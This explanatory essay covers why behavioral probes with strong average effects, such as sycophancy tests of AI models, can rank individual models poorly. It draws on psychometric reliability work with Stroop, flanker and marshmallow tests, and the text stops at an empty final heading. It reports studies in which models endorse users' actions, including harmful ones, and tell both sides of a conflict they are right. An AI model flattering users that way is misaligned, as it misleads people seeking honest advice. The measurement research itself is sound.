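# Why behavioral tests with strong average effects can fail to rank individual AI models

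## Two meanings of a reliable test

A behavioral test of an AI model, or probe, puts the model in a set situation and scores what it does. For example, a user might state a false belief, or ask for advice after plainly behaving badly. Researchers use probes to learn how AI models behave in general and to compare particular models, such as two companies' models or two checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in its training). Psychologists test people for the same two purposes, and they have long known that a test can describe people in general very well and still sort individuals badly. The same statistics apply to AI if each model is treated as one individual, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* (2025) does.

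### Flattery in every model

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is a good example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 3,027 requests for personal advice. GPT-4o, one of the eleven, judged whether each reply openly endorsed what the user had done or planned, openly did not, or took no side. The researchers dropped the replies that took no side. In the rest, the models endorsed the user 77% to 94% of the time, while human advisers, a mix of top-voted Reddit commenters and professional columnists, did so 39% of the time. The *Science* version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' average rate as 48% higher than the human one. That means 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

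This looks like a robust effect, meaning an average result that reappears in nearly every repetition of a study. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a closely related earlier study, found much the same. It introduced a test named ELEPHANT, on which all eight models scored above the human level on four measures, including emotional validation (76% of replies on average, against 22% for people). The two teams overlap and used the same advice questions, so the agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems.

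The test does not reliably show which of the eleven models flatters most. Five of them have endorsement rates between 90.3% and 91.3%, and chance in the sample of replies typically shifts each rate by about one point, so the order among the five is close to arbitrary. The three models below 80% are clearly lower. The scoring rule affects the order more than chance does. If endorsements are counted as a share of all the questions, instead of a share of the replies that took a side, GPT-4o drops from third place to eighth and GPT-5 rises from sixth to second. Cheng and colleagues tried this rule as a check on their average, and nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more than people did, so the main finding mostly held even though the order changed.

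People usually want such a ranking to describe a disposition, meaning a model's lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. The range needs stating because behavior can change with how the model is accessed. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave models both sides of the same personal conflict and counted how often a model told each party that they were in the right. DeepSeek's model did this in 82% of cases through the programming interface that developers use and in 43% through the public chat site, so the claim that it is more sycophantic than another model could be true for one and false for the other.

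### Three questions

A behavioral test raises three separate questions: whether the effect exists on average, whether the test ranks individuals consistently, and whether that ranking predicts anything outside the test.

The advice study answers the question about the average, at least for models of its time, but newer models may differ. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged the moral verdicts of eleven more recent models, and the verdicts of one, Anthropic's Opus 5, did not change.

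Showing that a test ranks models consistently requires different evidence, because researchers have to test the same models more than once and compare the rankings. Huang and Zhang did this with differently worded pushback. Three wordings in which the user asserted the opposite verdict, with varying confidence, produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated ones). Three civil challenges that asserted no verdict also produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.88. But the average correlation between the two kinds of pushback was −0.01. Whether a researcher finds a consistent ranking could therefore depend on whether they count both kinds as the same test.

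Prediction outside the test is a matter of validity, the degree to which a score supports the interpretation people put on it. A test can rank models very consistently and still lack validity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave every item to each of 25 models 30 times. The models' scores on the five resulting scales barely changed between runs (correlations of at least 0.965). Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them does not explain the low average. Only verbosity showed much of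 a correlation (0.40), and even that figure is uncertain with 25 models.

### True score and error

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, starts from one line:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average an individual would get over all the repetitions and conditions that the claim covers. Error is anything else that affected the score on a particular occasion, such as randomness in the model's replies, an unlucky draw of questions, or a mistake by the judge. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, so they estimate the amount of error by retesting the same individuals and measuring how much their scores change relative to one another.

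Across a group of models, the observed scores then vary for two reasons. The models' true scores differ, which is the between-model variance, and error scatters the scores further, which is the error variance. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from lasting differences between the individuals. The usual estimate from repeated testing is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, write it in its simplest form:

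ICC = between-individual variance / (between-individual variance + error variance)

An ICC near 1 means that almost all the spread in scores reflects real differences, while an ICC near 0 means that a second run would produce an almost unrelated ranking. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) uses a fuller version of the ICC, with a third term in the denominator for shifts that move everybody's score together between sessions.

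The same paper traces a good deal of confusion to the word "reliable". To an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that nearly always replicates. To a psychologist who studies differences between people, a reliable measure is one that ranks people consistently. It is safer to call the effect that replicates robust, and to keep reliability for consistent ranking, because the two can pull in opposite directions. The strength of an average effect depends on the standardized effect, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the observed scores:

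standardized effect = mean effect / √(between-individual variance + error variance)

Error variance is in the denominator of both the ICC and the standardized effect, so more error lowers both. Between-individual variance is the numerator of the ICC but appears only in the denominator of the standardized effect. Larger real differences between models therefore make the ranking more reliable but reduce the standardized effect.

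### Two probes

Suppose two probes each measure how often a model sides with a user who is in the wrong, minus how often people do, in percentage points. On probe A, models average 30 points. Their true scores have a standard deviation of 3, and a single run adds error with a standard deviation of 5. On probe B, models average only 10 points, but their true scores have a standard deviation of 10, with the same error per run.

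For Probe A, the total variance is 3² + 5² = 34, so the standard deviation is 5.83. The standardized effect is 30 / 5.83 = 5.1, and the ICC is 9 / 34 = 0.26. For Probe B, the total variance is 10² + 5² = 125, so the standard deviation is 11.2. The standardized effect is 0.89, and the ICC is 100 / 125 = 0.80.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect (points) | 30 | 10 |
| True spread between models (SD) | 3 | 10 |
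| Error in one run (SD) | 5 | 5 |
| Standardized effect | 5.1 | 0.89 |
| ICC | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of models that one run puts in the right order | 67% | 85% |

(The last row assumes that true scores and errors follow bell curves. A coin toss would get 50%.)

Probe A is excellent by the standards of experimental research. Its average effect is five SDs above zero, so practically every model will show flattery in every run. With Probe B, about one model in five will score below zero, and a skeptic could reasonably doubt that models in general flatter at all.

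For ranking models, though, Probe B is more reliable, because the models' true scores differ more on it and the measurement error is the same. On Probe A, a model one SD above the average has a true score of 33 and a model one SD below has 27, a gap of 6 points. Each measured score has its own error, so the error in the difference has an SD of about 7 points, and roughly one run in five will put the two models in the wrong order. On Probe B, the corresponding true scores are 20 and 0. The error in the difference still has an SD of about 7 points, but the gap is 20 points, so the order is reversed only about once in 400 runs.

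Low reliability also limits what a ranking can predict. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Even if flattery on Probe A correlated perfectly with some harm measured without error, a single run would show a correlation of only about 0.51, compared with 0.89 for Probe B.

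### Why the name "paradox"

Hedge and colleagues named this pattern after retesting people on classic laboratory tasks that produce strong average effects. In the best known, the Stroop task, people are slower to name the color of the ink when the word spells a different color. As the Psychonomic Society's *Reproducible studies may not generate reliable individual differences* explains, the task is similarly hard for everyone. That makes the effect easy to replicate but makes it hard to tell who is better at the task.

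Selection helps explain this. Experimenters keep tasks that give clear average effects, and a task does so partly because people differ little on it. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI probes. A prompt that makes every model flatter users produces a striking result, but researchers who keep such prompts and drop those with mixed results may be discarding the ones that distinguish between models.

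A robust effect can have low reliability without any paradox. Krajcsi points out that the standardized effect depends on the sum of the two variances while reliability depends on their ratio, which can't be inferred from the sum alone. The combination seems contradictory only if reliability is taken to mean low noise, when the usual index compares noise with the differences between individuals. Statisticians worked this out in the 1970s. Krajcsi also doubts that anyone has shown that robust effects usually have low reliability. Many of the studies behind that impression used tasks whose score is a difference between two conditions, and difference scores tend to have low reliability anyway.

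The ratio does seem to be the right measure for AI models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied when the order of small models on ordinary capability benchmarks would match the order of larger models trained on the same data, using 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they measured how far apart the models scored and how much one model's score varied over its last few checkpoints. The ratio of these two numbers predicted whether the order would hold, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither number alone did. This ratio is not an ICC, and the benchmarks tested knowledge and skill rather than behavior, but the same logic applies.

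### Large effects that still rank well

A large average effect is not evidence that a probe ranks models poorly. If the two SDs in Probe A were swapped, so that the true SD was 5 and the error SD was 3, the mean would still be 30, the total variance 34 and the standardized effect 5.1, but the ICC would rise from 0.26 to 0.74. Adding 20 points to every model's score would not change the ICC. How well a probe ranks models depends on the spread of the true scores and the size of the error, neither of which can be determined from the mean.

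In their sycophancy study, Cheng and colleagues also gave the eleven models about 6,500 statements in which people mention doing something harmful or dishonest. The models endorsed 47% of these on average, compared with 87% for the advice questions, and their rates varied more, ranging from 22% to 71%. In average and spread, the harmful statements resemble Probe B and the advice questions resemble Probe A. Yet the published counts give nearly the same ranking for both sets of prompts. The top seven models are in the same order, and the rank correlation across all eleven is 0.94. The advice questions therefore produced a usable ranking despite their high average, although some of the agreement is luck, because five of the models have very similar rates on those questions.

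The agreement depends on the scoring rule. If endorsements are counted as a share of all replies, the rank correlation between the two sets falls to about 0.5, largely because GPT-5 drops from second place on the advice questions to second from last on the harmful statements. The judge found an explicit verdict in only 8% of GPT-5's replies to the harmful statements.

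## Why strong effects in cognitive tasks rank people poorly

The tasks that Hedge and colleagues retested measure attention, perception and self-control. Psychologists designed them to study how the mind works in general. Later researchers also used them to compare people, for example by relating self-control to brain structure or psychiatric diagnosis.

### Seven tasks, two sessions

Hedge and colleagues recruited three groups of undergraduates (50, 62 and 42 people, mostly women). Each student did the same tasks twice, in 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart. Two groups did four self-control tasks, and the other did three tasks of attention and perception.

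In this version of the Stroop task, students press a key for the ink color instead of naming it aloud. A student's score, the Stroop cost, is their average reaction time when the word and ink color conflict minus their average when the two match. In the flanker task, students press a key for the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The flanker cost is calculated the same way as the Stroop cost. Each student did 240 trials per condition in each session, a large number for the field.

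The average effects are about as robust as anything in psychology. In Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same procedures, the Stroop effect replicated in every attempt. The rankings were much less impressive:

| Score | ICC | Pairs of people in the same order both times |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop cost | 0.60, 0.66 | 70%, 73% |
| Flanker cost | 0.40, 0.57 | 63%, 69% |
| Go/no-go errors (pressing a key when one should hold back) | 0.76, 0.76 | 77%, 77% |
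| SNARC effect (faster left-hand responses to small numbers, right-hand to large) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Navon global precedence (seeing a large letter before the small letters that form it) | 0 | 50% |
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70 to 0.91 | 75% to 86% |

(Two figures in a row come from two groups of students. The last column follows from the ICC if scores follow bell curves and the group average stays put.)

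With groups this small, the ICCs are imprecise. In the first group, the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.61 for the flanker effect and from 0.31 to 0.78 for the Stroop effect, so it isn't clear that the Stroop task ranks people better. But only one of the main task scores had an ICC above 0.8, a level that psychologists often call excellent. That was an error score from the Navon task, and its ICC falls to 0.74 without one student who had an extreme result.

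The Navon task shows the starkest contrast between a strong average effect and poor ranking of individuals. People identify the large letter faster than the small ones, and this advantage was highly robust, yet its ICC was 0. The global cost, which measures how much conflicting small letters slow people down when they identify the large one, also had an ICC of 0. It is a poor example of the paradox, though, because its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

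The students differed enough for a test to tell them apart. The impulsivity questionnaire, which they filled in twice, ranked them consistently, and their task scores varied about as much as those of general-population samples in other studies. Real changes in the students over three weeks are unlikely to be the main problem, because most of the key scores agreed about as poorly between two halves of a single session as between different sessions.

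The flanker task had lower ICCs than the Stroop task because students differed less in their true flanker costs. The typical error in one student's score was about 15 milliseconds for the flanker cost and 21 to 24 for the Stroop cost. The flanker task was therefore more precise, and measurement error alone does not explain the results. If we ignore shifts in the group average between sessions, the published ICCs and errors imply that the students' true flanker costs had a standard deviation of roughly 12 milliseconds in the first group and 17 in the second, compared with roughly 26 and 33 for their true Stroop costs.

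### What subtraction does to a ranking

Most of these scores are differences between two conditions, and the difference usually has a lower reliability than either condition alone. If the two conditions have equal variances and independent errors, then:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Here "correlation" means the correlation between people's observed scores in the two conditions. If each condition has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.7, the difference between a person's two scores has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33.

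Suppose scores in each condition have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from true differences between people and 20 from error, and the covariance between the conditions is 70. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then 100 + 100 − 2 × 70 = 60. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 40, leaving only 20, or a third of the total, for true differences. Most of the variation between people in each condition comes from traits that affect both, such as general speed, and the subtraction removes it.

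Subtracting general quickness helps experimenters who consider it a nuisance, because the average effect then stands out more clearly. In the flanker data, reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had an ICC of only 0.40. By the same back-calculation as before, the true spread between students shrank from 40–45 milliseconds in the single conditions to about 12 in the difference. The error shrank less, from 24 and 32 milliseconds to 15.

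If the errors of 24 and 32 milliseconds had been independent, they would have combined to 40 milliseconds. The actual error was much smaller, presumably because a student who is slow on a given day is slow in both conditions, so that part of the error also cancels. The formula overestimates the error in such cases.

Many AI probes have the same structure. A researcher might ask a model factual questions neutrally, ask them again with a user insisting on a wrong answer, and score how much more often the model gives the wrong answer under pressure. Subtracting the neutral rate makes sense because a model that gets many questions wrong anyway would otherwise look sycophantic. But if models differ a lot in how often they are wrong in both conditions, the difference can rank them badly even when each condition alone ranks them well. When replies are sampled separately, there is also nothing like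 a student's slow day that affects both conditions, so subtraction may cancel less of the error.

This problem is smaller when baseline scores vary little. Suppose that the models' pressured scores have a standard deviation of 10 points but their neutral scores have one of only 2, because nearly every model answers the neutral questions correctly. With the same reliabilities of 0.8 and the same correlation of 0.7, the difference now has a reliability of 0.73. Students in the flanker task likewise rarely made mistakes when the arrows agreed, so the difference in errors mostly reflected mistakes on the conflicting trials. Its ICCs were 0.58 and 0.72, higher than those of the reaction-time cost. Subtracting one human average from every model's score, as Probes A and B do, leaves the reliability unchanged.

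Hedge and colleagues warn against dropping the baseline, because a consistent ranking may then reflect something nobody meant to measure. In this example, the pressured score alone has a reliability of 0.8, but the ranking may reflect ignorance. I would be more comfortable with a probe whose developers publish the scores from both conditions and the reliability of the difference.

Fitting a mathematical model of decision-making does not solve the problem either. Such models split performance into components such as a person's caution and the time they need to perceive the stimulus and make the response. Researchers can then calculate how much each component changes between conditions. Grange and Schuch (2022), in *A spurious correlation between difference scores in evidence-accumulation model parameters*, found that the differences in these two components correlated at about −0.70 across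 people. They then simulated data in which the two conditions did not differ, and a strong negative correlation still appeared. They advise against using these two differences to compare individuals.

### Larger bodies of evidence

Three groups of students in one laboratory are limited evidence, but *Measurement reliability of cognitive tasks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects results from larger studies. Enkavi and colleagues drew on 154 papers with 17,550 people and found an average retest reliability of 0.61 for 36 tasks related to self-regulation. Larger samples tended to give lower figures. A plausible reason is that estimates from small studies vary widely and researchers publish the higher ones. If so, 0.61 is too high. Huang, Luan and colleagues retested 198 people on ten tasks related to impulsivity, and the median ICC of the 20 effects they scored was 0.44.

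Reliability looks worse in brain imaging. Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments with 1,008 people who had done tasks in a scanner, and the average ICC of the measured brain activity was 0.397. In two further datasets, the ICCs for eleven tasks ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Imaging studies usually subtract brain activity in one condition from activity in another. In *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation*, for example, people returned after a year. Activity in the single conditions had good reliability in some brain regions, but the contrast between judging oneself and judging other people had poor reliability.

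The results behind these averages vary a lot between tasks and between ways of scoring the same task, so the averages don't show how reliable a particular test is. Researchers have to measure that for each test, and often they don't. Zhu and colleagues note that out of thousands of publications on the dot-probe task, a popular measure of attention to threatening images, only 13 reported its reliability.

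### Too little difference or too much noise

Psychologists agree that the usual scores often rank people poorly, but they disagree about why. Hedge and colleagues mainly attribute it to people being too similar. Rouder and Haaf give more weight to how researchers compute the scores. Snijder, Tang and colleagues set out to test Rouder and Haaf's argument in *On the Psychometric Evaluation of Cognitive Control Tasks*.

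Their argument starts from the fact that a reaction time varies a great deal from one trial to the next, even for the same person in the same condition. Averaging over trials reduces this noise but does not remove it. If a person does L trials in each condition, the error variance of their difference score is twice the trial variance divided by L, so:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + 2 × trial variance / L)

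The reliability of "the Stroop task" is therefore not a fixed property of the task. It depends on L, which the researcher chose.

Zhu and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Stroop and flanker data in which the variation between trials was about eight times the true variation between people. If this is a ratio of standard deviations, the formula becomes L / (L + 128). Reliability would then be 0.28 with 50 trials per condition and 0.65 with 240, close to the Stroop results above. Reaching 0.9 would take 1,152 trials per condition.

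A hierarchical model is designed to separate trial noise from true differences between people without requiring that many trials. It uses every trial, instead of one average per person, and estimates both kinds of variation together. It also pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when the data are noisier. Suppose the average Stroop effect is 60 milliseconds and someone scores 120 on a test with a reliability of 0.28. Most of the excess is probably luck, so a simple version of the model would estimate that person's true effect at about 77 milliseconds.

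Snijder and colleagues applied such a model to four tasks, including the Stroop. Of the people they recruited online, 128 completed all 30 sessions over six weeks, 15 of which repeated earlier ones. Each task came in three versions, designed partly to bring out differences between people. The usual scores still did not measure these differences reliably, with an average correlation of 0.39 between test and retest. With the hierarchical model, the average was 0.85, and only one of the twelve combinations of task and version fell below 0.75.

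Removing trial noise probably doesn't account for all of this large improvement. If trial noise were the only problem, two halves of one session would agree about as poorly as two sessions, after adjusting for length. For the Stroop effect, agreement averaged 0.73 between halves but only about 0.33 between sessions. Correcting the retest figure for noise within sessions gives roughly 0.33 / 0.73 = 0.45, while the model's figure was above 0.75 in every version of the task. Other features of the model must have contributed. For example, it uses the logarithm of reaction time, so it scores people somewhat differently, by how much conflict slows them in proportion to their speed.

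In the simplest case, the reliability from a hierarchical model estimates how well people's rankings would agree if each person did an unlimited number of trials, so a high value doesn't mean that the ranking from the existing trials is reliable. If everyone did the same number of equally noisy trials, the model pulls all the scores toward the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The same would be true of AI models that each answered the same number of equally noisy prompts. The hierarchical model can help show whether there are true differences worth measuring with more data, and it can improve the order when some individuals have noisier data than others.

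Removing noise did not make scores on different tasks correlate, either. Snijder and colleagues found average correlations between tasks of 0.01 with the usual scores and −0.01 with the model. Zhu and colleagues think researchers have studied this problem too little and should establish what a task's score measures before trying to make the score more reliable.

*Rethinking the Reliability Paradox* (Haaf, 2025) questions the assumption that individual performance is too noisy. Haaf tracked how people's effects varied over the course of an experiment and found them surprisingly stable, even across sessions, once there were enough trials. On this account, the effects replicate because they are consistent within each person and similar across people, and this similarity also keeps the correlations between sessions low. Haaf therefore proposes calling it a "reliability corollary" instead of a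 "paradox". This was a conference talk, so it carries less weight than a full study, but it fits the small flanker errors that Hedge and colleagues found.

Both explanations can be true of the same task, but they lead to different decisions. More trials reduce the noise, and they are usually cheap to run on AI models, but they don't make the true differences bigger. With enough trials, a researcher could reliably rank people whose Stroop effects differ by 5 milliseconds, or AI models whose flattery rates differ by half a percentage point, but would still need to show that such small differences matter.

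### Comparing groups

Low reliability is a problem for comparisons between groups as well as between individuals. Karvelis and Diaconescu show this, and quote several papers that claim it matters only for individuals. They think the mistake comes from using "group effect" for two different things. One is an effect within a group, such as everyone being slower when word and ink color conflict in the Stroop task. The other is a difference between groups, such as patients being slowed more than healthy people by that conflict. Similarity between people makes an effect within a group easier to detect, but not a difference between groups, because patients and healthy people differ along the same dimension as any two individuals do.

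Random error leaves the raw gap between two groups unchanged on average. What it does is spread out the scores within each group, so the gap becomes smaller relative to that spread. If researchers know for certain who belongs to which group, and the test is equally reliable in both, then:

observed standardized difference = true standardized difference × √ICC

Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups large. If the true difference were that size and the test had an ICC of 0.40, like the flanker cost in the first group of students, the observed difference would be about 0.51 standard deviations. A study with two equal groups would need about 123 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 49 if the test had no measurement error.

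The measured difference between groups shrinks further if the measure used to form the groups is also noisy, because some people land in the wrong group. This can happen when researchers split people into "high" and "low" impulsivity at the median of a questionnaire. The measured difference is then approximately the true difference multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.70 for the questionnaire and 0.40 for the task, about 53% of the true difference would remain.

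A task with low reliability can still separate two groups if their averages are far enough apart, as Hedge and colleagues noted, but using it to diagnose individuals is much harder. According to Karvelis and Diaconescu, to identify 80% of patients and 80% of healthy people correctly, a test needs an observed difference of at least 1.66 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. With an ICC of 0.40, the true difference would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations.

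The same arithmetic applies to groups of AI models. Probe A from the previous section had an ICC of 0.26. Suppose that on this probe, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, truly flatter users more than closed ones by one standard deviation, or 3 points. In a single run, the standardized difference would be about 0.51, and a researcher would need roughly 119 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than the eleven that Cheng and colleagues tested. Without measurement error, about 31 would be enough.

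## What delay-of-gratification tests showed about judging individuals

Psychologists have retested people on tasks like the Stroop many times, but they have mostly given the marshmallow test to each child once and then checked years later how the child's life had turned out. These studies provide a lot of evidence about whether the test predicts later outcomes, but very little about whether it would rank the same children the same way if they took it again.

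The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues began testing delay of gratification in the late 1960s at a Stanford University nursery school. An adult offers a child of about four a treat, such as a marshmallow, and then leaves the room. The child can call the adult back early and get that treat, or wait until the adult returns and get a larger one. The score is how long the child waits, up to 15 or 20 minutes in the original studies.

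### What helps children wait

Mischel first used the task as an experiment on what makes waiting easier. In some versions, the adult covered the treats or suggested a way to think about them, such as imagining that marshmallows are clouds. In *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* (2019), Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues analyzed the waiting times of 543 of the original children across 21 versions. They estimated that children waited about twice as long in a version one standard deviation easier than average.

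How long a child waits also depends on trust in the adult. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin had an adult promise children better art supplies twice before the marshmallow test. Children then waited about 12 minutes on average if the adult had kept the promises, and about 3 minutes if the adult had broken them.

Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 75 children aged three and four. When the adult brought the promised supplies, children later waited 734 seconds on average, out of a possible 900. When she meant well but came back with nothing, they waited 535 seconds. When she announced that she was keeping the best supplies for herself and brought other ones, they waited 394 seconds. The shares who waited the full 900 seconds were 72%, 40% and 28%, respectively.

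The 340-second gap between the first and last groups is nearly as large as the standard deviation of waiting times among Mischel's original children, 368 seconds. So a few minutes of an adult's behavior can change waiting times by about as much as children ordinarily differ from one another. This is good evidence about what affects waiting in general. It also suggests that some children in an ordinary test may give up early because they have less reason to trust the adult, rather than less self-control.

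### Predicting school achievement

The test became famous for its second use, as a measure of a child's self-control. Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990) contacted the families of 185 of the original 653 children when the children were adolescents. Waiting time predicted later outcomes only in the version where the treat was visible and the adult suggested no strategy for waiting. They called this version the diagnostic condition. For the 35 children from this condition with scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, waiting time correlated at 0.57 with the math score and 0.42 with the verbal score.

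With 35 children, the 95% intervals run from 0.29 to 0.76 for math and from 0.10 to 0.66 for verbal, so the true correlations could have been fairly weak or very strong. There were theoretical reasons to expect the diagnostic condition to work best, but focusing on the condition where a correlation appeared tends to exaggerate the correlation.

*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used a much larger sample of 918 children from ten sites across the United States. The children took the test at age four and a half, with a limit of seven minutes, and about 55% waited the full time. The researchers focused on the 552 children whose mothers had not completed college, partly because fewer of them waited the full time (45%, against 68% of the others).

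Among the 552 children, waiting time correlated at 0.24 with scores on math and reading tests at age 15. This is about half the size of the original correlations, though it is within the wide confidence interval for the verbal score and just outside the interval for math. When the researchers adjusted for family background, the home and the child's early abilities, the association fell by two thirds, to 0.08. When they also adjusted for the child's skills and behavior at the time of the test, it fell to 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. Waiting time had almost no association with mothers' later reports of behavior problems, even before adjustment.

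Most of the remaining association came from whether a child waited at least 20 seconds. After the first set of adjustments, children who waited between 20 seconds and two minutes scored 0.23 SDs higher at age 15 than those who gave up before 20 seconds, and so did children who waited the full seven minutes. The test may therefore have identified a small group of very impulsive children without usefully ranking the rest.

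### Why analysts of the same data disagreed

Michaelson and Munakata (2020) ran a preregistered analysis of the same dataset in *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*. They found significant associations with three of five adolescent outcomes, including problem behavior, for which Watts and colleagues had found no significant association. Scoring may partly explain the difference, because Michaelson and Munakata recorded only whether a child waited the full seven minutes, while Watts and colleagues used the length of the wait. But Michaelson and Munakata also found that social support explained the associations better than self-control did. If they are right, the test predicts later behavior partly because it reflects a child's surroundings, which fits the experiments on trust.

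Falk, Kosse and Pinger thought Watts and colleagues had been too pessimistic. In Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, Kosse says the new data essentially confirm the original result, with a somewhat smaller effect. They estimate that the new study's shorter time limit explains a third of the gap between its result and the original. That is plausible for the unadjusted correlation, because achievement kept rising with waiting time up to the limit. It is less plausible for the adjusted results, which showed no further rise after the first 20 seconds.

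Their other objection was that the adjustments removed too much. With one control variable and all three variables in standard units, the adjusted association is:

adjusted association = (r<sub>WA</sub> − r<sub>WC</sub> × r<sub>CA</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>WC</sub>²)

W is waiting time, A is achievement, C is the control, and each r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose waiting time and achievement correlate at 0.24, and the control correlates at 0.35 with waiting time and 0.50 with achievement. The adjusted association is then (0.24 − 0.35 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.35²) ≈ 0.07.

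The formula gives 0.07 whatever the control is, but the interpretation depends on the control. If the control is family income, and income leads both to longer waiting and to better grades, then most of the original correlation had nothing to do with self-control. If the control is how many letters and numbers a child knows at three, self-control may have helped the child learn them. If it did, that knowledge is what economists call a bad control, because adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to study.

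Watts and colleagues controlled for factors that can't result from a child's self-control, such as birth weight and the mother's education, and for others that might, such as school readiness at three and reading skills at four and a half. They explained that they chose these controls because they wanted to know what an educational program might achieve. Their fullest set of controls is meant to estimate the effect of teaching children to wait without changing anything else about them. A small adjusted figure is informative for that purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that self-control in a broader sense doesn't matter. Collins, in *Is the marshmallow test just a measure of affluence?*, adds that the study can't settle whether family background or the child's own characteristics drive later success, and wasn't designed to.

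The unadjusted 0.24 is the relevant number for someone who only wants to forecast how a child will do, because a forecast can be useful whatever causes the correlation. If the forecaster already knows the child's family background and early test scores, the adjusted number is relevant instead, and the marshmallow test adds little.

### Following the children into adulthood

Benjamin and colleagues, a team that included Mischel, Shoda and Peake, surveyed 113 of the original Stanford children at an average age of 46. They asked about eleven outcomes, including net worth, income, credit card problems and education. Because the children had done different versions of the task, the researchers scored each child's wait relative to the expected wait for that version and for the child's age and sex. The average correlation between these scores and the outcomes was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.05.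 The team had predicted a very small correlation before looking at the data.

They also built an index of self-control from 86 responses per person. One was the preschool wait, and the rest were personality ratings, made by parents when the participants were 17 and by the participants themselves at 27 and 37. The index had an average correlation of 0.19 with the outcomes, and leaving out the wait made no real difference.

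Ratings from age 17 predicted the outcomes as well as those from age 37, so the data don't support the idea that the ratings did better than the marshmallow test because they came decades later. The number of responses seems to matter more. A single rating had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the outcomes, the same as the wait had among the 34 people who had done the diagnostic version, although with so few people the figure for the wait is very uncertain. One wait may therefore be about as informative as one questionnaire item, which wouldn't be expected to predict much.

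Almost all of these participants had a college degree, and their average net worth was $1.8 million, so the result may not hold for other groups. The cohort that Watts and colleagues studied is more varied, and researchers later surveyed 702 of its members at age 26. Waiting longer was associated with more education (a correlation of 0.17) and a lower body mass index (−0.17), but not with the other seven outcomes, which included earnings, depression and police contact. When the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, the association with education fell to 0.04.

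### Prediction and consistent ranking

The correlations can be turned into a rough measure of how well the test judges individuals. Take two people at random and guess that the one who waited longer will do better:

| Predictor and outcome | People | Correlation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and SAT scores, math and verbal (Shoda and colleagues) | 35 | 0.57, 0.42 | 69%, 64% |
| Wait and achievement at 15 (Watts and colleagues) | 552 | 0.24 | 58% |
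| Wait and education at 26 (same cohort) | 702 | 0.17 | 55% |
| Wait and mid-life outcomes, average (Benjamin and colleagues) | 113 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 86-response index and the same outcomes | 113 | 0.19 | 56% |

(The last column assumes bell curves, which capped waiting times don't follow, so it is approximate.)

Collins, in *The marshmallow test held up OK*, finds it surprising that such a simple test predicts as well as it does. That seems fair, because few seven-minute measurements at age four predict anything at age 15. But predictions that are right 58% of the time are a poor basis for a decision about a particular child.

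None of these figures estimates the test's reliability, which would require testing each child twice. Krajcsi's formula does set a lower limit. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation between the measures can't exceed the square root of either one's reliability, so the test's reliability must be at least the square of the correlation. For a correlation of 0.24, the minimum is 0.06. Watts and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a test that ranks children almost at random and with one that ranks them almost perfectly.

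The weak results in mid-life don't show low reliability either, because a reliable measure can fail to predict a later outcome. For example, shoe size at age four is easy to measure consistently but presumably doesn't predict net worth.

On the logarithmic scale that Benjamin and colleagues used, waiting times among children who did the same version of the test had an SD of 2.47, about three times the SD between versions. Some of that spread must come from lasting differences between children, and some from whatever affected a child on the day, such as having just eaten. With only one wait per child, researchers can't separate the two. The later cohort has the same limitation, because researchers assessed each child's delay of gratification only once, according to *Early Parenting Effects on Childhood Delay of Gratification and Adolescent Allostatic Load*.

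### Evidence from retests

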